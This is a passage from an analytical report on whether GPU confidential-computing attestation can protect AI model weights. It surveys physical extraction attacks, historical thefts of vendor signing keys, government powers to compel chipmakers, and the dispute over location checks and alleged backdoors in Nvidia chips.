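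Their position has a practical basis. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully protecting memory against physical attacks would add significantly to the cost of owning a server. Intel also told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update, so those processors will stay vulnerable.

Nvidia's public statements are less consistent. Goodin found the company claiming that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", although Nvidia's threat model excludes some physical attacks.

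Excluding physical access is reasonable if the attacker is an ordinary criminal and the server is in a well-run data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's sites. Its author argues that attaching a device to a live server would involve several people and probably leave traces.

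A state has more ways to get physical access to a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery, and legally compelled access as possible routes. DDRop requires only one brief visit, after which the attacker can do everything else through software. A technician who regularly replaces memory modules would have an ordinary reason to open the server.

The attacker may not have to enter the data centre. With TEE.fail, a state can buy an Intel server, extract its certification key in its own laboratory, and use that key to forge quotes elsewhere. Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, points out that an Intel quote doesn't show where the machine is. If a key broker accepts any genuine Intel processor, guards around the developer's rented cluster don't prevent this attack, because the attacker uses a key from a processor outside the cluster.

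The state would still have to get the developer's software to connect to its machine, perhaps through a corrupt administrator at the cloud company or by redirecting the connection. An attacker with a stolen Nvidia certifying key would need the same access, but the key used here costs much less to obtain.

### One device's key and the vendor's key

None of these attacks gave researchers a vendor key, which could certify new devices. The TEE.fail team obtained a key that Intel had certified for one processor, and the AMD attacks recovered secrets from individual chips. An attacker with such a key can produce any number of false reports, but they would all appear to come from the same device.

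| | Key extracted from one device | Vendor's certifying key |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can impersonate | That device, from any computer | Any number of new devices |
| How a state could get it | By attacking one device, possibly its own | By theft, infiltration or legal order at the vendor |
| Effect of a list of known device keys | Blocks the key unless its device is on the list | Blocks new devices unless the attacker gets them added |
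| Effect of revocation | Ends its use without affecting other devices | May also invalidate the certificates of genuine devices |
| Who revokes it | The vendor | The vendor, which the state may control |

Revocation can be slow even when a weakness is public. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable platforms kept their trusted attestation status for months after two disclosures in 2022, ÆPIC Leak and SGX.Fail. Academic researchers report their findings to the manufacturer, but a state that extracted an attestation key would keep that secret and might use the key only once.

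Cheap extraction also makes it less of a constraint that each extracted key covers only one device. A state could buy 100 servers, extract 100 keys, and switch to another key whenever the vendor revoked one. It would have to repeat the physical work for each key, whereas someone with a certifying key can create another identity in a fraction of a second.

The two cases would be even more similar if a vendor kept copies of its chips' secrets, since one theft could then expose them all. The Ritual engineer thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly do this, but labels the claim speculative.

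Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places, or requiring proof of a machine's location. Secret Network, one of the affected blockchain services, restricted its network to a list of known machines and stopped accepting new ones. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already had such restrictions or added them. Intel has proposed that a machine's operator sign a certificate so that customers know who has custody of the machine.

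These measures would stop an attacker using a key extracted from a processor in a distant laboratory, but not a state using malicious firmware signed with Nvidia's own keys. Intel can revoke a processor's key if it learns that someone has extracted it, and has good reason to do so. But if a state has taken control of Nvidia's signing process, the weight owner has to rely on a revocation service run by the company that the state controls.

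## Cases in which a supplier's keys were stolen or its products secretly controlled

A state that wanted to certify its own GPUs or approve its own firmware would need the vendor's keys, which none of these laboratory attacks obtained. Intruders have taken comparable keys from several other suppliers since 2010, and two intelligence services secretly owned a company that sold encryption machines. The two cases closest to GPUs are a 2022 break-in at Nvidia and a 2023 leak from the computer maker MSI. No public evidence suggests that either exposed the root keys behind GPU attestation.

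### Keys that sign whatever a server asks

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a signed statement that this person has logged in. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of the company's private signing keys to forge tokens for other people's accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to China and lists the US commerce secretary among its victims.

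Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul*, the company had paused its manual replacement of such keys, so the old one still worked. It should not have worked on business and government email, but Microsoft (2023) explained that the mail system's developers had wrongly assumed a software library would check which kind of key had signed a token. Storm-0558 could therefore use the key to open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. It got into 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

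The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June, about a month after the first known break-in, through an alert its security team had written for unusual mailbox access. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said the most likely explanation was that the key had been in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It later admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

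The closest equivalent in GPU attestation is the key that signs NRAS verdicts. A key broker that accepts a verdict without seeing the evidence behind it is in the same position as the mail server. The State Department caught the intrusion because it had paid for access to Microsoft's log and ran its own check on it. A weight owner who keeps the GPU's evidence can similarly check NRAS. The developers' mistake is also relevant because Nvidia has separate families of keys for devices and manifests, so a verifier has to check which family signed a certificate as well as whether the signature is valid.

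DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that web browsers accepted as proof of a website's identity. An intruder entered through its public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers two weeks later, and created the first false certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) found that the intruder had compromised all eight certificate-issuing servers, and identified 531 false certificates.

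DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, in a room with strong physical protection, and the servers had no direct connection to the internet. The intruder reached them through other machines on the company's network and did not have to copy the keys, because the module signs what the attached server sends it while a key is active. Staff activated each key with a smartcard, but DigiNotar had no record of when they had done so. Some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key. The smartcard for certificates used in shop payments had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, so the intruder probably couldn't use that key.

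DigiNotar's revocation service also had a flaw that GPU verifiers should guard against. According to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the service normally answered "good" for any certificate number it had no record of. The false certificate for Google's websites was missing from DigiNotar's records, so browsers checking it would have received "good". On 1 September the company changed the service to answer "revoked" for unknown numbers.

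Even that change might not catch every false certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues warn that the intruder could have issued certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones, differing only in the public key and its identifier. If the same were possible with Nvidia's certificates, a revocation service that checked only serial numbers against production records would still accept the false certificate. The service would have to compare the whole certificate or its public key.

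DigiNotar found 128 of the false certificates in a routine check on 19 July and more over the following days. By the end of July it believed it had dealt with the intrusion, but it had missed a certificate for Google. From 4 August someone used that certificate to intercept traffic from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The attacker probably planted false entries in the internet's address directory to send users to the wrong servers. An attacker with a stolen Nvidia certifying key would also need a way to get between the two parties to a connection.

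In late August, an Iranian user posted on a Google forum that the Chrome browser had warned him about the certificate. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. A developer with a list of known GPU keys can similarly reject a certificate even when all the signatures are valid. DigiNotar went bankrupt after the attack. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities about the attack.

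### Secrets belonging to individual devices

RSA, a US security company, sold small devices called SecurID tokens that display a changing login code. Each token contains a secret seed *s*, and the code at time *t* is a function of the two:

*c* = *F*(*s*, *t*)

An RSA login token calculates a code from a secret seed, and the customer's login server calculates the same code from its own copy of the seed. Anyone else who has the seed can do so too, without the token. In 2011, intruders stole seeds from RSA after an employee opened a malicious email attachment. RSA detected the intrusion itself and announced it that March. Within months, attackers used information from the theft against the defence company Lockheed Martin. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, tens of millions of people used the tokens at the time, and security companies also link this theft to Storm-0558.

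The reported theft of keys from Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards, took much longer to surface. A SIM card contains a secret key that it shares with the mobile operator. Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ* (2015) reproduces part of a report by the news website The Intercept, based on documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden. The documents described a joint operation in 2010 by the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ. Business Insider's *The NSA and Britain's intelligence network hacked the largest SIM card maker* reports that Gemalto could find no trace of the operation when The Intercept contacted it.

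Six days after the report, Gemalto (2015) concluded that an operation "probably happened" but denied a massive theft of keys. It had detected suspicious activity on a French site's office network in June 2010, and a month later someone sent one of its customers malicious emails that appeared to come from Gemalto. The company said it kept SIM keys on separate networks and had found no intrusion into them. It believed the agencies had intercepted keys on their way from suppliers to mobile operators. It noted that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in the documents came from SIM suppliers, and that the interception had failed against Pakistani operators, who used its secure transfer system.

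Gemalto had a commercial interest in this conclusion and reached it quickly, almost five years after the events. But it gave specific details about the documents, and even by its own account, two state agencies stole device secrets without its knowledge.

A similar theft could happen to GPUs if copies exist of the secrets fused into them. However, RSA and Gemalto had to share their secrets because their customers needed them to check codes or recognise SIM cards. A verifier needs only the public half of a GPU's key, so Nvidia doesn't have this reason to keep or send copies of the private half.

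### Keys that sign software and firmware

Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, installed drivers signed with the real keys of two Taiwanese companies, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows accepted them. An antivirus company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010, several months after the attackers had built the first signed driver. Investigators have never publicly established how the attackers got the keys. Researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, so states were probably willing to misuse the signatures of suppliers unconnected to the target.

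Attackers have continued to use this method. MITRE ATT&CK's *Subvert Trust Controls*, a catalogue of attack techniques, lists many examples, including a malicious installer signed in the name of the software company Trading Technologies, for a product that was still available on the company's website in 2022. In such a case, the customer downloads the file from the right place and finds a valid signature. The same would be true for a weight owner who installed a backdoored driver through Nvidia's ordinary update process.

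#### Nvidia in 2022

The extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's corporate network in February 2022 and claimed to have taken 1 terabyte of data, including source code for GPU drivers. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employee passwords and proprietary information but did not confirm the amount. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the group published about 20 gigabytes.

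The published files included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates with their private keys. Within days, researchers found malware signed with them (TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* gives early examples). According to Threatpost, the malware included programs for remotely controlling a victim's computer and a tool for collecting stored passwords. Both certificates had expired, but ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows would still load drivers signed with them because it applied weaker rules to certificates issued before 29 July 2015.

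These keys identify Nvidia's software to Windows. They can't certify a GPU, sign a manifest or make a GPU accept new firmware, and nothing Lapsus$ published is known to do any of these things. The breach also came a month before Nvidia announced the H100, its first GPU with confidential computing. It is therefore poor evidence of how well Nvidia protects its attestation keys today.

An extortion group reached private signing keys inside Nvidia, including old ones that still had some use, and then announced what it had done. An intelligence service with the same access would have had no reason to publish anything, and could have looked for documents about how Nvidia makes and stores its other keys. Storm-0558 appears to have prepared this way at Microsoft, where it searched internal documents in 2021 for information about identity systems.

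Attackers who break into a supplier may also use that access to reach other organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024), summarising its investigation of Lapsus$ and related groups, describes them as often using one victim's network to get into another's.

#### MSI in 2023

In March 2023 an extortion group claimed to have stolen 1.5 terabytes of data from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards, and demanded $4 million (Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*). The group later began publishing the files. In early May Alex Matrosov, founder of the firmware security company Binarly, announced that the files contained two kinds of private keys.

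One kind of leaked key signs MSI's firmware updates, and Binarly (2023) counted 57 affected products. Matrosov explained in TechRadar's *Intel investigating BootGuard security key leak following MSI hack* that an attacker with such a key could create a malicious update that the customer installs with MSI's own tools.

The other kind belongs to Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware that a computer runs. The computer's manufacturer creates a key pair and permanently programs the hash of the public key *K* into the chip. In simplified form, the check at start-up works as follows:

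1. The chip reads a public key *K*′ from the firmware and confirms that *H*(*K*′) equals the stored *H*(*K*).
2. It uses *K*′ to check a signed file, the key manifest, which authorises a second key.
3. It uses the second key to check another signed file, the boot policy manifest, which covers the first block of start-up code.

A thief with the private keys can sign replacement code that passes every step. The manufacturer can't easily stop this, because switching to a new key would require changing the hash in chips that customers already own. Security experts in Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* therefore expected the problem to last. The number of affected products is uncertain. Binarly's account from July gives 166, while most press reports from May give 116.

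Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* lists Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro among the other companies whose devices trusted a leaked key. It also questions Intel's explanation that the key came from sample code. Intel told the technology site ServeTheHome that it was investigating the reports (*Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023). Computer manufacturers generate their own Boot Guard keys, so the leak didn't expose the keys Intel uses to certify its processors.

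A similar leak followed at Clevo, a Taiwanese laptop maker. According to a presentation by UEFI Forum (2025), the industry body for start-up firmware, the researcher Thierry Laurion told Binarly in March 2025 about a firmware update package that contained user manuals, internal tools and Boot Guard private keys. An attacker could have obtained the keys without breaking in.

MSI's keys are the closest public equivalent to Nvidia's GPU firmware-signing key, since both control what a chip will run from the moment it starts. If GPUs permanently store the key that checks their firmware, a theft of Nvidia's signing key would leave it with the same problem as MSI. Nvidia could tell verifiers to reject the bad firmware, but it couldn't stop existing GPUs from running it.

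### A company owned by two intelligence services

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the machines designed with encryption they could break. The BND left in the early 1990s and the CIA remained until 2018. Most of the company's employees didn't know who owned it.

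The product itself was sabotaged, so even perfect protection of the signing keys would not have helped customers. Switzerland's neutrality was a reason to trust the company, but buyers could not infer from it who really owned the company.

Nobody could secretly buy Nvidia in the same way, because it is one of the world's most valuable listed companies. A state would have to recruit staff or use a legal order, and the order might not need to be secret. Nvidia also employs far more engineers than Crypto AG did who might notice a weakened circuit. Even so, Crypto AG is strong evidence that a deliberate flaw can remain in commercial security products for decades, including ones bought by governments with their own intelligence services.

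### How long discovery took

| Case | Route in | What the intruder could do | Time to discovery | Who discovered it | Closest power in GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | Secret purchase | Read governments' encrypted messages | About 50 years to full exposure | Journalists | Changing the design |
| Stuxnet's certificates, 2010 | Unknown | Install drivers that Windows accepted | Several months | An antivirus company | Signing firmware |
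| Gemalto, 2010–2011 | Employees' and customers' communications; deliveries of keys | Decrypt some mobile phone traffic | Almost 5 years | A whistleblower and journalists | Copying fused secrets |
| RSA, 2011 | Malicious email | Calculate customers' login codes | During the intrusion | RSA | Copying fused secrets |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Public web servers | Impersonate websites | 9 days for the first batch, 7 weeks for the Google certificate | DigiNotar, then a user in Iran | Certifying devices |
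| Nvidia, 2022 | Corporate network | Sign Windows malware | Days | The intruders published the keys | Signing firmware, but only for Windows |
| MSI, 2023 | Company network | Sign firmware for many products | About 2 months | The intruders published the keys; Binarly identified them | Signing firmware |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Unknown | Read email | About a month after first known use; theft date unknown | The State Department | Signing NRAS verdicts |
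| Clevo, 2025 | Keys left in a firmware package | Sign start-up firmware | Unknown | An outside researcher | Signing firmware |

Only RSA and DigiNotar found the problem themselves, and DigiNotar missed the certificate that did the most harm. In the other cases, the supplier's customers learned of the problem only when an outsider discovered it or the thief announced the theft.

The shorter detection times may also be too optimistic for model weights. Storm-0558 kept returning to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and the false Google certificate reached hundreds of thousands of people. Each use gave someone another chance to notice. A state that wanted one developer's weights might have to deceive one key broker only once.

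### What Nvidia publishes about protecting its keys

Nvidia has publicly described only some of its defences against such thefts. Even its most detailed account, which covers the security chip in a switch tray, doesn't mention whether the keys are in hardware security modules, whether the root key is offline, or how many employees have to approve its use. AMD publicly says it keeps its root key in hardware security modules.

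The website of Nvidia's device identity service has a section for certificate policies, which normally explain how a certificate authority generates, stores and uses its keys. It also has a page for reporting a compromise. This page is useful because outsiders made most of the discoveries in the table, but it depends on someone outside Nvidia recognising a leaked key or a false certificate.

Given what happened at DigiNotar, a weight owner with enough buying power could ask Nvidia to show which computers can send requests to its signing modules and whether it keeps the logs somewhere those computers can't alter. DigiNotar stored its logs on the compromised servers, and the intruder tampered with them. The owner could also ask whether anyone compares the number of certificates issued with the number of chips made. A general assurance that Nvidia undergoes audits would be weaker evidence. DigiNotar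 paid a security firm for regular audits and penetration tests, yet the intruder still found outdated web servers and a weak administrator password.

### Why the cases give no rate

These cases make vendor compromise plausible, but nobody can calculate its probability from them. Suppose that ten thefts of important signing keys have become public. If *q* is the proportion of thefts that ever do, the real number is about

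10 / *q*

That gives a total of around 12 cases if 80% become public and 200 if only 5% do. No one knows the actual share, *q*, and it is probably lowest for the careful states that a weight owner should fear most. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many suppliers kept their keys safe over the same period, which is rarely reported.

None of the cases in the table shows a thief copying a well-protected offline root key, so they are weak evidence of how likely Nvidia is to lose its own. An offline root key stays disconnected except on the rare occasions when its owner needs it to sign another key. Microsoft's token key, DigiNotar's active keys and the keys in MSI's source code were much more exposed.

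But one of the lower keys is enough to certify a fake GPU, and Nvidia has to use those keys whenever it makes new chips. The DigiNotar case is the most relevant to them, because the intruder only had to send requests to a working signing system.

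## Whether a government can compel a chipmaker, and the dispute over Nvidia's chips

A government with legal authority over a chipmaker can order its staff to hand over a private key, sign a piece of firmware or certify a device, so it may not need to break into signing systems the way DigiNotar's intruder did. No chipmaker is publicly known to have received such an order for its attestation keys. The closest American precedents concern an email company and a phone maker.

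### Lavabit and the demand for a private key

Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas, run by its founder, Ladar Levison. In June 2013 the FBI obtained a court order to record who was communicating with Edward Snowden's account. Lavabit's encryption hid this information, so in July prosecutors obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected the connections of all its roughly 400,000 users.

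Levison first supplied the keys as 11 pages of tiny print, which prosecutors called illegible. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He complied, then closed the service in August. Court orders prevented him from telling his customers why.

A federal appeals court upheld the penalties in April 2014. It did not decide whether the law allows the government to demand such a key, because Lavabit had not properly raised the issue in the lower court. The case shows that a US judge can force a company to surrender a key, but the legal basis remains uncertain.

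Lavabit's keys also had a different purpose from Nvidia's. They gave the FBI access to traffic it already had permission to collect, while a GPU-certifying key lets whoever holds it make false statements about devices. A court might find it harder to justify ordering Nvidia to surrender such a key.

When the court papers became public in October 2013, GoDaddy, which had certified Lavabit's key, revoked the certificate because someone else now had the key. No outside company could revoke Nvidia's root certificate.

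### Apple and the demand for a signature

In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it ran only software that Apple had signed. The judge therefore told Apple to write a version of its operating system without the erase feature, restrict it to this one phone and sign it.

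The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of powers they already have. Before applying it to an outside company, a judge considers how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the government needs its help. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and argued that it would endanger all its customers.

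The Justice Department wrote in a footnote to its reply that it had not asked for Apple's source code and signing key because it thought Apple would find that less acceptable. It offered handing them over as an alternative and cited Lavabit.

Another magistrate judge, in New York, refused a similar request in a drugs case that February. He reasoned that Congress had considered giving the government this power but had not done so. In March the FBI got into the California phone with outside help, and the government withdrew its request, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

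The order against Apple is the closest precedent for compelling a chipmaker to sign GPU firmware, because secure boot on a GPU also depends on the vendor's signature. An order for a device certificate might be easier to obtain, since signing one takes moments, while Apple's engineers would have needed weeks to comply. Nvidia could reply, as Apple did, that the real burden is the loss of customers' trust. The All Writs Act would fit a criminal investigation of a company running smuggled GPUs much better than a secret operation against a foreign AI developer.

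### Surveillance directives under FISA

The US government has a more secretive power for foreign intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order an "electronic communication service provider" to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The provider must give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" and keep the operation secret. A special court approves the programme's general rules but not each target. A provider can challenge an order in that court, mostly in closed proceedings.

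In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include any service provider with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, but exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. The change followed court rulings that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside the old definition. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording narrowly, but that promise is not in the statute. Congress extended the programme for only two years, to April 2026, so its scope can change at each renewal.

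Nvidia may count as a provider when it rents out GPUs through its own cloud service. It's less clear whether designing a chip or running NRAS gives the company "access" to a customer's equipment. Weights being sent to a rented cluster might count as communications, because US law defines electronic communication to include almost any transfer of data. No public ruling has decided whether "assistance" can include signing a false certificate or malicious firmware.

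### Technical capability notices in Britain

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. This can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. An independent judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the recipient must not reveal that it exists without the minister's permission. Companies outside the UK can also receive one.

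In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups worldwide. Apple couldn't read these backups if a customer had switched on Advanced Data Protection, which leaves the keys on the customer's own devices. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users instead of building a way in, and challenged the demand before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April the tribunal rejected the Home Office's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

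The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new, narrower notice in September, limited to British users' data. The Home Office neither confirms nor denies individual notices, so customers may not learn the terms on which a dispute like this ends.

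Nvidia might be subject to a notice if one of its online services makes it a telecommunications operator, a term the Act defines broadly. But a power to demand a false certificate would go well beyond a power to remove encryption. Apple could comply with British law by withdrawing an optional feature, while Nvidia would have a harder choice because its customers in every country rely on the same root.

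### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any secrets they learn from it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to request this help. The law doesn't mention keys or signatures, but its wording is broad enough that an official could argue it covers both.

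Chinese officials deny that the law requires companies to install backdoors. Some legal scholars argue that Article 7 states a general duty whose limits depend on other laws. No published case settles the question, and a company that objected would be unlikely to get an independent hearing.

Even under the broadest reading of the law, an agency would still need to reach someone with the right access. Nvidia has offices in China, but its attestation documentation doesn't show whether anyone there can send requests to a signing system. An agency might also approach a Chinese citizen working for a supplier outside China.

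| Power | What it might obtain from a chipmaker | Public test | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US demand for a key | A signing key | Lavabit had to comply, but the appeals court did not decide whether the demand was lawful | A court can forbid disclosure |
| All Writs Act | Signed firmware, perhaps a certificate | One judge ordered it and another refused; no appellate ruling | A court can seal an order, but Apple's was public |
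| FISA Section 702 | Assistance with surveillance, perhaps including a signature | None for compelled signing | Part of the directive |
| UK technical capability notice | Removal of encryption, perhaps changes to software | Apple challenged a notice about cloud backups, not signing | The Act forbids disclosure |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Any of these, on a broad reading | None published | The law requires it |

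### Which states have leverage over Nvidia's keys

The United States has the strongest legal position. Nvidia has its headquarters in California and also stores an intermediate key for its switch trays there. The US government uses export licences to decide which countries Nvidia may sell its best chips to, so it can pressure the company without a court order.

The US government has also gained physical access to some exports. Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer. China blochează cipurile AI H200* describes a rule that H200 GPUs made in Taiwan for Chinese customers must first go through a US laboratory for testing, which lets the government charge a 25% tariff. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a GPU there, but Chinese buyers have to trust that nobody does.

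A government could also act through a chip factory on its territory. If the factory handles GPU secrets or sends public keys for certification, the government could order local staff to copy the secrets or add a false request, possibly without Nvidia's management finding out. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The risk depends on where Nvidia provisions its GPUs, which its attestation manuals don't specify.

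China can withhold access to its market. Nvidia sold just over $17 billion of products there in its 2025 financial year, mostly H20s, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*. A supplier with that much revenue at stake has a reason to answer a regulator's questions, and perhaps to show it confidential designs.

That leverage has since shrunk. A US commerce official said a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China by July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026 (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

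### The proposal to check where chips are

The public dispute over Nvidia's chips began with smuggling. US rules bar the sale of its most advanced GPUs to China, but the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth had reached the country in three months of 2025. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes a common route, in which a shell company legally imports GPUs into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

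Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members introduced a House version a week later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate", but did not specify which ones. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also supported exploring location checks.

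The best-known technique uses the attestation key that the GPU already has. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the GPU a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds puts the GPU within a distance of

*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 kilometres

If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 500 kilometres away, and mainland China is much farther. A slow network or a slow signature can only make the GPU look more distant. The method fails if someone has copied the GPU's key, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer for a GPU in China. Using the method would therefore give smugglers a new reason to extract keys from GPUs.

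The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft amendment from July 2025, lists this as one of several acceptable methods and allows "secure software or firmware enabled mechanisms". It would also accept a certified promise from a US-headquartered company that it keeps continuous control of its chips.

Timing replies from existing keys adds no new secret to the GPU, and could help a weight owner confirm that a machine is in the expected data centre. New firmware for this purpose, though, would be more closed code, signed by Nvidia, that customers can't inspect.

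### China's allegation about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a less powerful GPU that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Washington had restricted sales of the chip in April and had just agreed to let them resume.

TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes a statement in which the Chinese regulator claimed that unnamed US experts had revealed mature technology for tracking and remotely shutting down Nvidia's chips. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. It cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

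The statement included no technical finding, such as a hidden command or a disabled chip. Nvidia's chips can plausibly support the location tracking it mentions, because a GPU that signs its identity can help a remote server estimate the GPU's location, as long as software on the host relays the messages. Remote shutdown is a separate claim, and the regulator offered no public evidence that the H20 had this ability or that anyone had used it.

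The regulator's underlying concern is still reasonable. China was buying chips from a company that was subject to American law and could sign new firmware for them at any time. Even if a Chinese inspector found no backdoor in July, an August update could add one. The regulator was in much the same position as an owner of model weights who fears that a state has compelled the vendor.

China also has commercial reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia, because it wants to support its own chipmakers, including Huawei and Cambricon. Chinese customs officials blocked the H200 in January 2026, and sources told the Financial Times that officials had warned companies against buying it without explaining why. In May Beijing banned an Nvidia gaming chip, the RTX 5090D V2. These restrictions are therefore poor evidence that the regulator found a backdoor.

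### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia responded in early August with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published in English and Chinese. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official. He denied that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and urged American policymakers not to require them.

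Nvidia argues that hostile parties would eventually gain access to a hidden control in its chips, and that anyone who discovered or stole it could disable hospital scanners, air-traffic systems and everything else that uses the chips. It says a kill switch would create a single point of failure, when good security relies on several layers of protection. The company also contrasts such a control with the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that governments and industry worked together to fix.

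Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government would have kept copies of the keys so that it could decrypt conversations when it had legal authority. Researchers found serious flaws, and users did not trust it. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users evade the government's access but did not let strangers decrypt conversations. Clipper is therefore stronger evidence that such schemes are hard to build and sell than that criminals will take them over.

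Nvidia accepts optional software that the customer controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone, but argues that a permanent hardware control is different because the owner can't remove it.

These arguments are persuasive against a remote shutdown function, but they apply less directly to the Chip Security Act, whose supporters say they never asked for such a function. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill requires only a reliable way to check that chips reach their intended customers, without satellite tracking or kill switches.

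The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also objects to location checks, warning that any such function could weaken the systems that depend on the chips, including those of US allies. The risk is real if the function requires new firmware or accepts remote commands, but smaller if software only requests a signed reply from the GPU. Even then, a central record of every GPU's location would be valuable to an intelligence service.

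Nvidia's warning about single points of failure also applies to its own attestation keys. Nvidia can't use them to switch off a GPU, but it could revoke the GPU's certificate. A key broker that requires attestation would then not release the model weights to that GPU, and the customer's model would not restart.

Nvidia's denial can't settle the question for outsiders. The company knows its products best and could lose customers around the world by lying publicly. But it also has a commercial interest in the answer, and a secret order could forbid it from giving a different one. Its statement also covers only the chips it has already made, not firmware that a government might order it to sign later.

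### From optional software to a condition for cloud companies

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built its own location check, which it had demonstrated privately but not released. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, which carries the report, describes the check as an optional update that would use the GPU's confidential-computing features and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. Software experts thought Nvidia could add the check without weakening its products' security.

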